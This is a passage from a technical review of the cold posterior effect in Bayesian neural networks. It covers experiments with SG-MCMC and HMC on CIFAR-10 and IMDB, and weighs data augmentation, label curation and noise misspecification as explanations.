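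Accepting this defence means accepting that a posterior probability of 99.9% for a model is not a 99.9% probability that the model is true, and that the uncertainty in a posterior does not include uncertainty about the model class. Many working statisticians would readily accept both points, since they don't believe their models are true. Scientists in other fields behave the same way. McLatchie and colleagues mention the Hubble tension, the conflict between the measured expansion rate of the universe and the rate that the standard cosmological model predicts. More measurements of the same kind would narrow an ordinary posterior, but they don't make cosmologists more confident in the model's parameters.

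The concession does more harm when nobody examines the model and other software acts on its uncertainty. Suppose a system predicts the alternating person's choices and requests help whenever its epistemic estimate is above 0.01 nats. It would stop requesting help before the hundredth choice, even though its predictions would still be no better than a coin flip.

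## What is the cold posterior effect, and how well is it established?

Wenzel and colleagues named the cold posterior effect in 2020, after finding that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than both a cooled posterior and a single network trained in the usual way. A year later, an experiment that used far more computation found little sign of the effect, even though its networks and datasets were almost the same.

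### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues used two standard tasks. The first was CIFAR-10, in which a network sorts small photographs into ten classes. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 50,000 photographs and tested it on 10,000 others. The second was IMDB, in which a network decides whether a film review is positive or negative. They trained a CNN-LSTM, a small network that reads text in order, on 20,000 reviews and tested it on 25,000 others. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

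Their SG-MCMC sampler treats the weights as a particle that moves with friction over the energy landscape. Each step keeps part of the previous momentum, pushes the weights downhill along a gradient computed from a small batch, and adds a random kick whose variance is proportional to $T$. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to $\exp(-U(w)/T)$. Without the kick, the basic algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a standard way of training networks. The same code can therefore do ordinary training at $T = 0$, Bayesian sampling at $T = 1$, or anything in between.

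To make the simulation more accurate, they rescaled the steps separately for each layer and lowered the step size to zero in repeated cycles. They saved networks at the ends of cycles, when the simulation is most accurate. On CIFAR-10, 1,500 passes over the data gave 27 networks to average, and on IMDB, 500 passes gave 7.

On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions at $T = 1$ were correct for 88.2% of test images, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and log-loss both improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions were better than those at $T = 1$ and those of the SGD network. On IMDB, accuracy at $T = 1$ was about 82%, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, on both tasks.

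These are large changes, because raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ counts every example $1/T$ times. At $T = 0.1$ the 50,000 photographs count as 500,000, and at $T = 0.0001$ they count as 500 million. At the best temperatures on IMDB, each review counts as between 5 and 100 reviews. Someone who believed the model would count each example only once, because copies contain no new information.

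The comparison with SGD somewhat favoured SGD. The CIFAR-10 baseline used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.002, which its designers had tuned for good test performance, while a prior variance of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of $1/(2n) = 0.00001$. On IMDB, SGD began to overfit after about ten passes, and Wenzel and colleagues reported its best results on the test set itself. Neither choice affects the comparison between temperatures, which is the stronger evidence.

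Other researchers had already used cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used SG-MCMC on deep networks with $T$ at 1/5 or lower. In one, by Li and colleagues, the temperature of $1/\sqrt{n}$ came from an implementation mistake. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the term that keeps a variational approximation near the prior, but papers on variational inference had used weights between 1/2 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

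### Is the sampler at fault?

A network may predict badly at $T = 1$ because the sampler failed to draw from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues tested four versions of this explanation and rejected them all.

They first checked whether the simulation was accurate. When it is, the particle's momentum follows a known distribution whose spread depends on the temperature, so the momentum can be used to measure the temperature. About 99% of these measurements should fall inside a 99% range. With both refinements, 98.9% did on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on IMDB, compared with 68% and 38% without them. A second temperature measure, based on the weights and their gradients, averaged 0.94 and 0.99 where the correct value was 1. This is good evidence that the steps were accurate, but a particle that never leaves one small region of the posterior can pass both checks.

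SG-MCMC also omits HMC's correction step, which rejects some proposed moves so that small errors do not build up. To test whether this matters, Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network at random from the prior and used it to label 100 artificial examples. This made the model correct by construction, so $T = 1$ had to be best on average, and any cold posterior effect would have come from the sampler. HMC and SG-MCMC both performed best at $T = 1$, and their predictions were almost identical. However, the networks had only ten units per layer, and both methods used the full dataset at every step.

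Small batches make the gradient noisy, which could raise the sampler's temperature above the intended value. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256, and a temperature below 1 was best at every size. The smallest batches have the noisiest gradients, yet they gave the lowest log-loss on both tasks.

The remaining possibility was that 27 networks were too few. The posterior at $T = 1$ is more varied than a cold one, so its average might need more members. Wenzel and colleagues fitted the log-loss for $S$ networks with the curve $C(S) = C_\infty + a_1/S + a_2/S^2$ to estimate the loss $C_\infty$ of an infinite ensemble. On CIFAR-10, $C_\infty$ was 0.341 nats at $T = 1$, compared with about 0.358 for the actual ensemble. More networks would therefore help, but not enough to match the cold posteriors.

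### Likelihood, prior and starting point

Inaccurate sampling apparently did not cause the effect, so researchers looked for a problem in the model itself. Many training techniques do not correspond to a proper likelihood. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Data augmentation replaces each image with randomly flipped and cropped copies and, in effect, averages their log-likelihoods. Wenzel and colleagues called such likelihoods "dirty", and their ResNet used both techniques.

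Wenzel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without augmentation and with a normalisation layer that treats each image separately. Most of the effect disappeared. The best accuracy was 87.8%, at $T = 0.019$, against 87.1% at $T = 1$, and the log-loss was about 0.39 nats at both temperatures. They called the result "slightly inconclusive" but doubted that dirty likelihoods caused the effect, mainly because the IMDB network already had a clean likelihood and still did better at $T < 1$.

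Wenzel and colleagues also rejected a proposal by Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov that a cold posterior is just the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, $p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}$. These values no longer add up to 1 across the labels. At $T = 1/2$, label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which total 0.82, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which total 0.5. Dividing by the total restores a valid likelihood, but the total depends on the network's weights, so the resulting posterior is not the cold one. Assigning the missing probability to an extra label that can never occur would preserve the cold posterior, but Wenzel and colleagues consider this un-Bayesian because the modeller knows that the label is impossible.

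The prior did badly when they examined it directly. They drew weights from it, ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images, and recorded how often each network predicted each class. A typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform. The prior therefore favours no class overall, but it puts most of its probability on networks that give nearly the same answer for a frog and a lorry, which is implausible for a model of photographs.

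The cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 remained at every variance tested for the Gaussian prior. Scaling the variance to the number of inputs of each layer, a common rule for choosing starting weights, did not remove the effect either, and overall performance fell.

Wenzel and colleagues then tried smaller training sets, where the prior has more influence, and ran SGD on the same energy function as the sampler. As the training set shrank, the performance of the posterior at $T = 1$ degraded much more slowly than that of SGD on CIFAR-10, but faster on IMDB. They concluded that the prior was probably involved but might not be the only cause.

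They could also rule out the idea that SGD benefits from starting at well-chosen random weights and that sampling destroys this advantage. They trained a ResNet with SGD, sampled for 500 passes, and switched back to SGD. The network returned to its earlier accuracy, so SGD could recover from the changes that sampling had made to the weights.

### The posterior at full cost

The evidence so far came from a sampler that needs little computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues tried to get as close to the exact posterior as they could by running HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept 240 from each, or 720 in all. This required as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training,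 compared with 500 for their SGD baseline.

No one can prove that such a chain has covered the whole posterior, but separate chains should at least give similar results. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard diagnostic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the two match. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Some individual weights differed widely between chains, but that matters less because very different weights can compute the same function.

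They used the IMDB network unchanged, and a ResNet-20 with the cleaner normalisation layer and a smoother activation function. They trained every method without augmentation and ran all the Bayesian methods at $T = 1$. The table gives each method's accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on corrupted versions of them.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
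| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SG-MCMC, Wenzel and colleagues' version | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| SG-MCMC, simplest version | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On the ordinary images, the posterior at $T = 1$ beat SGD by six percentage points and a deep ensemble by one. HMC also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, and the best accuracy and log-likelihood on IMDB and on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the image task. On five small regression datasets it usually did better than the alternatives, often by a wide margin. So the ordinary posterior of a neural network does not generally perform badly.

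These results don't show that HMC beats SGD as people normally use it. Image classifiers are almost always trained with data augmentation, and Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% accuracy that way, compared with 89.6% for HMC. The gap is large, although the networks differ slightly and Izmailov and colleagues used only 40,960 of the training images. They left out augmentation because its randomness interferes with HMC and it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood.

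### The conflict over film reviews

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on IMDB at temperatures of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$, and cooling slightly improved calibration. With the same architecture, Wenzel and colleagues had found the best performance at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.2. Neither group used augmentation on this task, so augmentation can't explain the disagreement.

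Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues give 1/40 in their main text and 1/50 in their appendix. This difference could matter because cooling also narrows the prior. As shown earlier, a posterior with prior variance 1 at temperature $T$ is identical to one with prior variance $T$ in which only the likelihood is tempered. Wenzel and colleagues' best temperatures on IMDB therefore correspond to prior variances between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes 1/40. Part of their gain from cooling may have come from a better prior scale, which Izmailov and colleagues had from the start. Wenzel and colleagues reported that rescaling the prior does not remove the effect, but they tested this only on CIFAR-10.

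Two findings count against the prior as the main explanation. Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior variance at $T = 1$ and found good performance over a wide range on both tasks, though making the variance too small hurt more than making it too large. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on IMDB with its default settings. At $T = 1$ they got an accuracy of 85.5% and a log-loss of 0.35 nats, compared with the 81% and 0.45 nats they cite from the original paper. If the default settings include the prior variance of 1, the original result was poor for a reason other than the prior variance.

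The sampler could also cause the effect. SG-MCMC has errors from its finite step size and its noisy gradients, and Izmailov and colleagues argue that both should spread the samples too widely, in which case cooling would partly correct for these errors. Checks by Wenzel and colleagues show that results on IMDB are sensitive to the sampler's details. When they removed the layer-by-layer rescaling and kept everything else, accuracy at $T = 1$ fell from 82% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The same change made hardly any difference on CIFAR-10. The two groups also emphasize different results in one of the original IMDB graphs. Wenzel and colleagues point out that a temperature below 1 was best at every batch size, while Izmailov and colleagues point out that performance at $T = 1$ was already good with large batches.

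Nobody has isolated the cause, but the rerun makes the original IMDB result look fragile. That result was the main reason to think that the effect persists under a clean likelihood. Without it, the case for this rests on a difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues used the original code and reproduced the CIFAR-10 effect with augmentation, but it disappeared when they turned augmentation off. They concluded that the effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

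Their own evidence also has gaps. The IMDB comparison used a single chain of 40 samples at each temperature. They did not repeat it on CIFAR-10, so their case against a cold posterior effect there relies on the sampler that needs less compute rather than on HMC.

### Corrupted images

The last column of the table shows worse results for the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of intensity. Many people had recommended Bayesian networks for this situation, but HMC, the most accurate method on ordinary images, was the least accurate on these. At high intensities, its average over 720 networks did worse than one SGD network.

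To study the problem with less computation, they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added random noise to the test images. SGD and HMC performed about equally well on clean digits, but HMC at $T = 1$ lost accuracy much faster as the noise increased. At one high noise level, SGD was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Changing the scale of the prior did not close the gap, but lowering the temperature to $T = 0.001$ made HMC about as robust as SGD.

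Izmailov and colleagues argue that HMC does worse than SGD on noisy images because each HMC sample fits the training data less well than an SGD solution does. On ordinary test images, the samples make different mistakes, and averaging removes many of them. On noisy images, the individual samples become so poor that averaging can't make up the difference. Cooling concentrates the posterior on weights that fit the data well, so each sample is better before averaging. Izmailov and colleagues expect cooling to help on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, but they had not tested this.

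This is a cold posterior effect in a network sampled by HMC without data augmentation. It doesn't conflict with the theory, because the argument that $T = 1$ is best on average assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data.

### How the effect varies

Wenzel and colleagues trained simple networks of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature fell as the networks grew. Cooling helps less in small networks with plenty of data. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample.

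Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, offer a possible reason for the link with size. They drew up to ten million samples from the posteriors of small networks and found that, as they added units, the distribution of many individual weights came to resemble the prior. In a network with more units than it needs, the weights can move in many directions without changing the fit to the training data. Along those directions, an approximate calculation gives a posterior variance equal to the prior variance. Cooling multiplies that variance by $T$, even though nothing in the data justifies narrowing it. If movement along those directions still changes predictions on new inputs, cooling would help a large network more. This link to temperature is a conjecture, but their results show that the prior can shape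 most of a large network's posterior.

Architecture seems to matter independently of model size. Arbel and colleagues conclude in their review that accounting for data augmentation does not entirely remove the cold posterior effect for some models. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 study for the same point and for the claim that the effect depends on architecture.

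The cold posterior effect also appears outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* tested Bayesian deep Q-learning on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, at five temperatures with 50 random seeds. Scores were higher at lower temperatures. The task has no human-labelled images, so neither photo augmentation nor the way people chose labels can explain this result. But game scores don't measure the same thing as predictive performance on held-out data. A deep Q-learning agent produces its own data, and its uncertainty can affect which actions it tries, so a cold posterior may raise the score by changing how the agent explores.

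## Do data augmentation and curated labels explain the effect?

Data augmentation probably accounts for most of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, and curated labels may account for some of the rest. In both explanations, the likelihood gives each training label too little weight, and cooling compensates for this. Neither explains every known case, and attempts to correct the likelihood directly have had mixed results.

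### How augmentation changes the likelihood

Researchers rarely write augmentation into a Bayesian model. They simply give an existing sampler randomly altered copies of the photographs. Kapoor and colleagues work out in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* what distribution SG-MCMC then samples from. Suppose there are $K$ possible alterations $t_1, \dots, t_K$, all equally likely. The sampler's random gradients average out over the copies, so the posterior becomes

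$$p_{\text{aug}}(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\big)^{1/K}.$$

Variational inference leads to the same formula.

The inner product is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives the label across the copies. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that this is not a valid likelihood, because the values for the different labels need not add up to 1. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.5 on its mirror image, with "dog" as the only other label. The geometric means are 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", which total 0.89. A network that gave "cat" 0.9 on both copies would have a total of 1. Because the total depends on the network, dividing by it would change the posterior, as it does for a tempered likelihood.

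The formula also gives each photograph a total weight of 1, however many copies the sampler uses, so each of $K$ copies has weight $1/K$. Compared with a posterior that counts every copy as a full example, this one is warm, with a likelihood temperature of $K$. Cooling it to $T = 1/K$ would give every copy full weight.

Full weight is usually too much, because a person labelled only the original photograph and the copies inherit that label. Nabarro and colleagues add that a photograph has infinitely many rotations, so counting each one fully would overwhelm any prior. Real augmentation lies between two extremes. If every alteration returned the photograph unchanged, the copies would add no information and a total weight of 1 would be correct. If the network's predictions on the copies were completely independent of one another, each copy would add separate information and deserve full weight.

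Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the independent case with a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly on curves. They shift each input so far that the curve's value at the shifted input is unrelated to its value at the original. The original point then has only $1/K$ of its proper weight, which is equivalent to multiplying its noise variance by $K$. If the prior variance of the curve is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, one observation normally moves the prediction at that input 91% of the way from zero to the observed value, but only 50% of the way with $K = 10$.

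### Turning augmentation off

In the most direct test, an ablation in the appendix of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, at $T = 1$ and $T = 0.1$. They ran it with and without data augmentation, using either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

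| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Batch | On | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | On | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | Off | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | Off | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped in both rows with augmentation and hurt in both rows without it. The type of normalisation changed overall performance but not the direction of the effect, so batch normalisation is not the cause.

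The table also shows that augmentation added about one percentage point of accuracy or less for the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$), but at $T = 0.1$ it added six points with batch normalisation and nine with filter response normalisation. We would expect this if the altered copies carry useful information that the ordinary posterior underweights.

The ablation has only one chain per setting and two temperatures, so it can't rule out a small benefit from milder cooling. Wenzel and colleagues' test without augmentation found a slight gain in accuracy at $T = 0.019$, which fits poorly with a loss of up to 3.5 points at $T = 0.1$. In both tests, however, most of the effect disappears without augmentation.

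Kapoor and colleagues varied the amount of augmentation instead of removing it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation and found the temperature that gave the lowest test log-loss for each. Horizontal or vertical flips alone, which give two versions of each photograph, worked best at $T = 1$. Random crops, with or without flips, give roughly 100 versions and worked best between 0.01 and 0.1. AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion, worked best at 0.0001 or lower. The best temperature thus fell as augmentation increased, which is harder to explain as an accident of one experimental setup.

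### A valid likelihood for altered copies

If the cold posterior effect arises because the augmented likelihood is invalid, a valid likelihood should remove it. Nabarro and colleagues built several valid likelihoods, which average the network's output over the augmented copies of a photograph before comparing it with the label. The probabilities of all labels then add up to 1, and the photograph's label counts only once.

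They averaged either the predicted probabilities or the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The choice matters when predictions differ between copies. Suppose the logits for two classes are (10, −10) on one copy and (−1, 1) on another. Their average is (4.5, −4.5), which gives the first class a probability of 99.99%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives it only 56%. Averaging probabilities therefore penalizes a network more when its predictions change between copies.

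Random crops produce too many copies to average exactly, so Nabarro and colleagues averaged over eight random copies at a time, which gives a lower bound on the true log-likelihood. They also fixed a small set of alterations in advance, for which they could compute the likelihood exactly. They then sampled 300 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each temperature.

The cold posterior effect remained in three of the four models, including the one that averages probabilities over the fixed set. That model's likelihood is both valid and exact, so an invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation. The effect disappeared only in the model that averages logits over the fixed set, which performed clearly worse than the others. Averaging probabilities over random copies at $T = 0.001$ gave the best result overall.

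Like Izmailov and colleagues, they found almost no effect without augmentation, but they interpret this differently. The argument that $T = 1$ is optimal applies only to a correct model. Augmentation makes predictions much better, so the model that includes it is probably closer to correct, and the absence of the effect in the worse model proves little. They tentatively suggest that the effect is absent there because that model is wrong, and that the prior or curation must cause the effect.

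Kapoor and colleagues call this interpretation highly questionable. They reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, and that nobody labels a photograph by considering all its possible crops and flips. In their view, the need for cooling is the sign of a misspecified model, so we should not suspect misspecification in a model that doesn't need it. The reply is fair, but a model can also predict best at $T = 1$ and still be poor, as Nabarro and colleagues' own worst model shows, so we can't tell from the temperature test alone which model is closer to the truth.

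### How many examples are the copies worth?

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute the effect to the correlation between augmented copies of the same observation. In their simplest case, they estimate an unknown mean $\mu$ from observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. They make $B$ copies of each observation and add fresh noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ to each copy.

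The copies of one observation share its original error. Their average therefore has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/B$ around $\mu$, however many copies there are. A model that treats them as independent assigns the average a variance of $(\sigma^2 + \sigma_\eta^2)/B$, which is too small. Tempering the likelihood by the ratio of the two variances corrects the mistake exactly:

$$T^* = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

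If both variances are 1 and there are ten copies, the true variance of the average is 1.1 and the assumed variance is 0.2, so $T^* = 5.5$.

This posterior is warm because the formula starts from a model that counts all $Bn$ copies as full examples. Ordinary SG-MCMC counts only $n$ examples, so we divide $T^*$ by $B$ to get the temperature in the usual convention. The best temperature is then 0.55, which is cold and consistent with the results above. In general, $T^*$ lies between 1 and $B$, and the usual temperature lies between $1/B$ and 1. The two temperatures give the same posterior when each is used with its own way of counting examples.

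Bachmann and colleagues connect the best temperature for a neural network to invariance, which means giving the same output for every augmented copy of a photograph. A mirrored photograph of a cat adds no information for an invariant network, so each photograph should count once and $T = 1$ should be best. A network that is not invariant learns something from the mirrored copy, and cooling accounts for this extra information by giving the data more weight.

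They tested this with a ResNet-20 whose layers make it largely insensitive to flips and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation considerably lowered the best temperature of an ordinary ResNet-20 but hardly changed that of the insensitive network. When they made the network almost fully invariant and used only flips and quarter turns, its loss at the ordinary Bayesian temperature was nearly as low as at the best one. When they added random rotations of up to 10 degrees, which the design does not cover, the best temperature moved away from the Bayesian one again.

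These experiments are good evidence because the theory predicted which networks would need cooling. Tempering the whole posterior and tempering only the likelihood also gave the same best temperature, which suggests that the effect comes from the likelihood. But the correction is exact only in simplified problems. In a real network the correlation differs between photographs, so each would ideally have its own temperature, and a single temperature can reduce the error but not remove it.

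Bachmann and colleagues also criticise the valid likelihoods described above for treating the altered copies as hidden causes of the original photograph, when in practice the copies are made from the photograph. They think this mismatch is why Nabarro and colleagues still saw the effect. Kapoor and colleagues derived another likelihood that accounts for the dependence between copies, but it was much harder to sample from and gave no significant benefit over simple tempering.

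### Labels that everyone agreed on

Aitchison suggests that the effect comes from how people assemble datasets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, required several online workers to agree. A photograph that might show a cat or a dog is therefore unlikely to appear in either dataset.

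In Aitchison's simplified model, $S$ people label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if all of them choose the same label. If one labeller chooses $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, then the probability that all of them do is

$$p(\text{all choose } y \mid x, w) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w) = p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

This is the tempered likelihood from the first section with $\lambda = 1/S$. The likelihood temperature is 1/3 with three labellers and 0.1 with ten.

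The model also explains why tempered probabilities don't add up to 1, which was Wenzel and colleagues' complaint. With two labellers, the earlier example of 0.9 and 0.1 again totals 0.82, and the missing 0.18 is the probability that the labellers disagree. Disagreement is therefore the extra label that Wenzel and colleagues dismissed as impossible, and it does occur during curation, but the published dataset leaves out the images that receive it.

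Aitchison argues against dividing by 0.82, the probability of agreement, even though every image in the dataset did reach agreement, because dividing would discard evidence about the weights. People disagree most about images near the boundary between two classes, so agreement on an image suggests that no boundary passes close to it, even before we know the label.

The match with a cold posterior is only approximate. A full treatment would include a term for the discarded images, $1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x, w)^S$, which favours networks that give uncertain predictions on ambiguous inputs. Calculating this term requires knowing which images the labellers rejected, so people usually leave it out. Test images usually go through the same selection too, yet people score them with the single-labeller probabilities $p(y \mid x, w)$. For both reasons, Aitchison expects the best temperature to be close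 to $1/S$ but not equal to it.

### Tests of the curation model

Aitchison began with artificial data from a known Gaussian process. Without curation, $\lambda = 1$ was best. With curated data and the standard way of training and testing, the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of labellers. A small neural network showed the same trend, but its best temperature was slightly below $1/S$.

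In one of the artificial tests, Aitchison trained on curated data in the standard way but scored the model on a test set that included the discarded images. The best temperature then returned to about 1. In this example, cooling helps because curation also removed ambiguous images from the test set. Someone who deployed the model on unselected images would have less reason to cool it.

For real data, Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, with the same balance of classes. As the temperature fell, the test error and log-loss changed by a factor of about three on the curated galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. However, Aitchison augmented both datasets with random rotations, so the comparison shows that curation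 strengthens the effect when augmentation is present, but not whether curation alone would produce it. Galaxies on which people agree are also easier to classify, which may contribute to the difference.

Aitchison also trained on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image, but the benefit almost disappeared with all 50. This agrees with the curation model, which predicts no need for cooling when all the original labels are available. The support is weak, however, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, much as cooling to $T = 0.02$ would. Any explanation in which the likelihood is too weak therefore predicts the same result, as Aitchison partly acknowledges.

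Finally, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The effect shrank as the noise increased, and eventually reversed. Aitchison argues that a bad prior over the weights would not produce this pattern, because label noise should have little influence on the prior. The result shows that the effect depends on clean labels. It can't show that the labels are clean because curators kept only images on which labellers agreed, since photographs that were easy to label from the start would produce the same result.

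The curation model also doesn't fully explain the size of the effect. Labellers agree on most CIFAR-10 images. Nearly half the images in CIFAR-10H received the same label from everyone, and more than three-quarters had at most two dissenters. Aitchison suggests that the effective number of labellers may be above 10, which would justify a temperature just below 0.1. But Nabarro and colleagues got their best result at $T = 0.001$, equivalent to 1,000 unanimous labellers, so something else must account for most of that cooling.

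In the ablation by Izmailov and colleagues, cooling helped only when the training code flipped and cropped the images. CIFAR-10 is equally curated with or without this augmentation, so if curation were enough on its own, some effect should have remained without it. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, discussed below, also cites the HMC results on CIFAR-10 as evidence against Aitchison's explanation, but those runs used only $T = 1$ and so did not test whether cooling would have helped. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), however, reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone. Curation is therefore a possible cause, but it doesn't seem to be the main one in the standard CIFAR-10 experiments.

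### Misjudging the noise

Labels can be less noisy than a model assumes, for example because the labellers all agreed. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue more generally that Bayesian neural networks overestimate label noise. They imagine labelling the same image twice. If one person says that a handwritten digit is a 7, we would be very surprised to hear a second person call it something else. A model with a suitable prior should likewise assign a low probability to the second label being different.

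They calculated the probability that a second label would differ from the first in a simple two-class model. It was 2% at $T = 1$, even with a prior that strongly favoured confident predictions, and about 0.4% at $T = 0.01$. Cooling brings the model closer to what most people believe about such datasets.

Adlam and colleagues also found a cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 using a Gaussian process that behaves like an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 45,000 photographs, and both accuracy and log-likelihood improved below $T = 1$. Their posterior includes no augmented images, so augmentation can't explain this case. But they had to sample the posterior, because it has no closed form for classification, and such a simple network is a poor model of photographs in other ways too.

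One experiment used Gaussian process regression, for which inference is exact, on 100 points drawn from a known process with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The model was fitted three times, assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 0.01. With the correct value, $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. The best temperature was below 1 when the assumed value was 1, and above 1 when it was 0.01. Overestimating the noise is therefore enough to produce a cold posterior effect, even with exact inference and an otherwise correct model.

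A smaller example shows what tempering can and can't repair. Suppose we estimate a mean $\mu$ and assume a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 0.25. Raising the likelihood of one observation to the power $1/\lambda = 4$ gives

$$\Big[\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2}\Big)\Big]^{4} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2 \times 0.25}\Big).$$

As a function of $\mu$, this is the likelihood with the correct noise variance, so the posterior over $\mu$ is exactly correct. The table gives the numbers for a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and four observations that average 2. The last column is the predictive variance for a fifth observation.

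| Model | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise variance 1, no tempering | 1.60 | 0.200 | 1.200 |
| Noise variance 1, whole posterior cooled to T = 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.050 | 1.050 |
| Noise variance 1, likelihood tempered at λ = 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.059 | 1.059 |
| Correct noise variance, 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.059 | 0.309 |

Tempering the likelihood corrects the posterior, but the predictive distribution still includes the assumed noise variance of 1, which makes it more than three times too wide. More data would not help, because the wrong noise level increases the log loss by 0.32 nats per prediction even when $\mu$ is known perfectly. Cooling the whole posterior sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood, so the posterior mean stays at 1.60.

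In their regression example, Adlam and colleagues apply the temperature to the whole predictive distribution, including the noise. That would reduce the first row's predictive variance from 1.2 to 0.3, close to the correct value, while leaving the mean unchanged. An ordinary cold posterior over network weights doesn't rescale a fixed noise level, so their example overstates how much cooling would improve the predictions of a regression network with fixed noise.

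Wenzel and colleagues' objection to tempered likelihoods doesn't hold in the example above, because the tempered curve becomes a proper Gaussian when multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on $\mu$. If the model also learns the noise variance, the factor depends on that variance. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) handles this by moving the factor into the prior. The prior over the network's weights stays the same, while the prior over the noise variance shifts towards smaller values, and more so at lower temperatures. In this setting, a colder posterior is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that the data contain little noise.

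### Stating the label noise directly

A classifier represents label noise through its predicted probabilities, which depend on the network's weights, rather than through a separate noise parameter. Sharpening the posterior over weights can therefore also reduce the label noise the model predicts, which doesn't happen in a regression with fixed noise. This helps explain why cooling the posterior can improve image classifiers so much.

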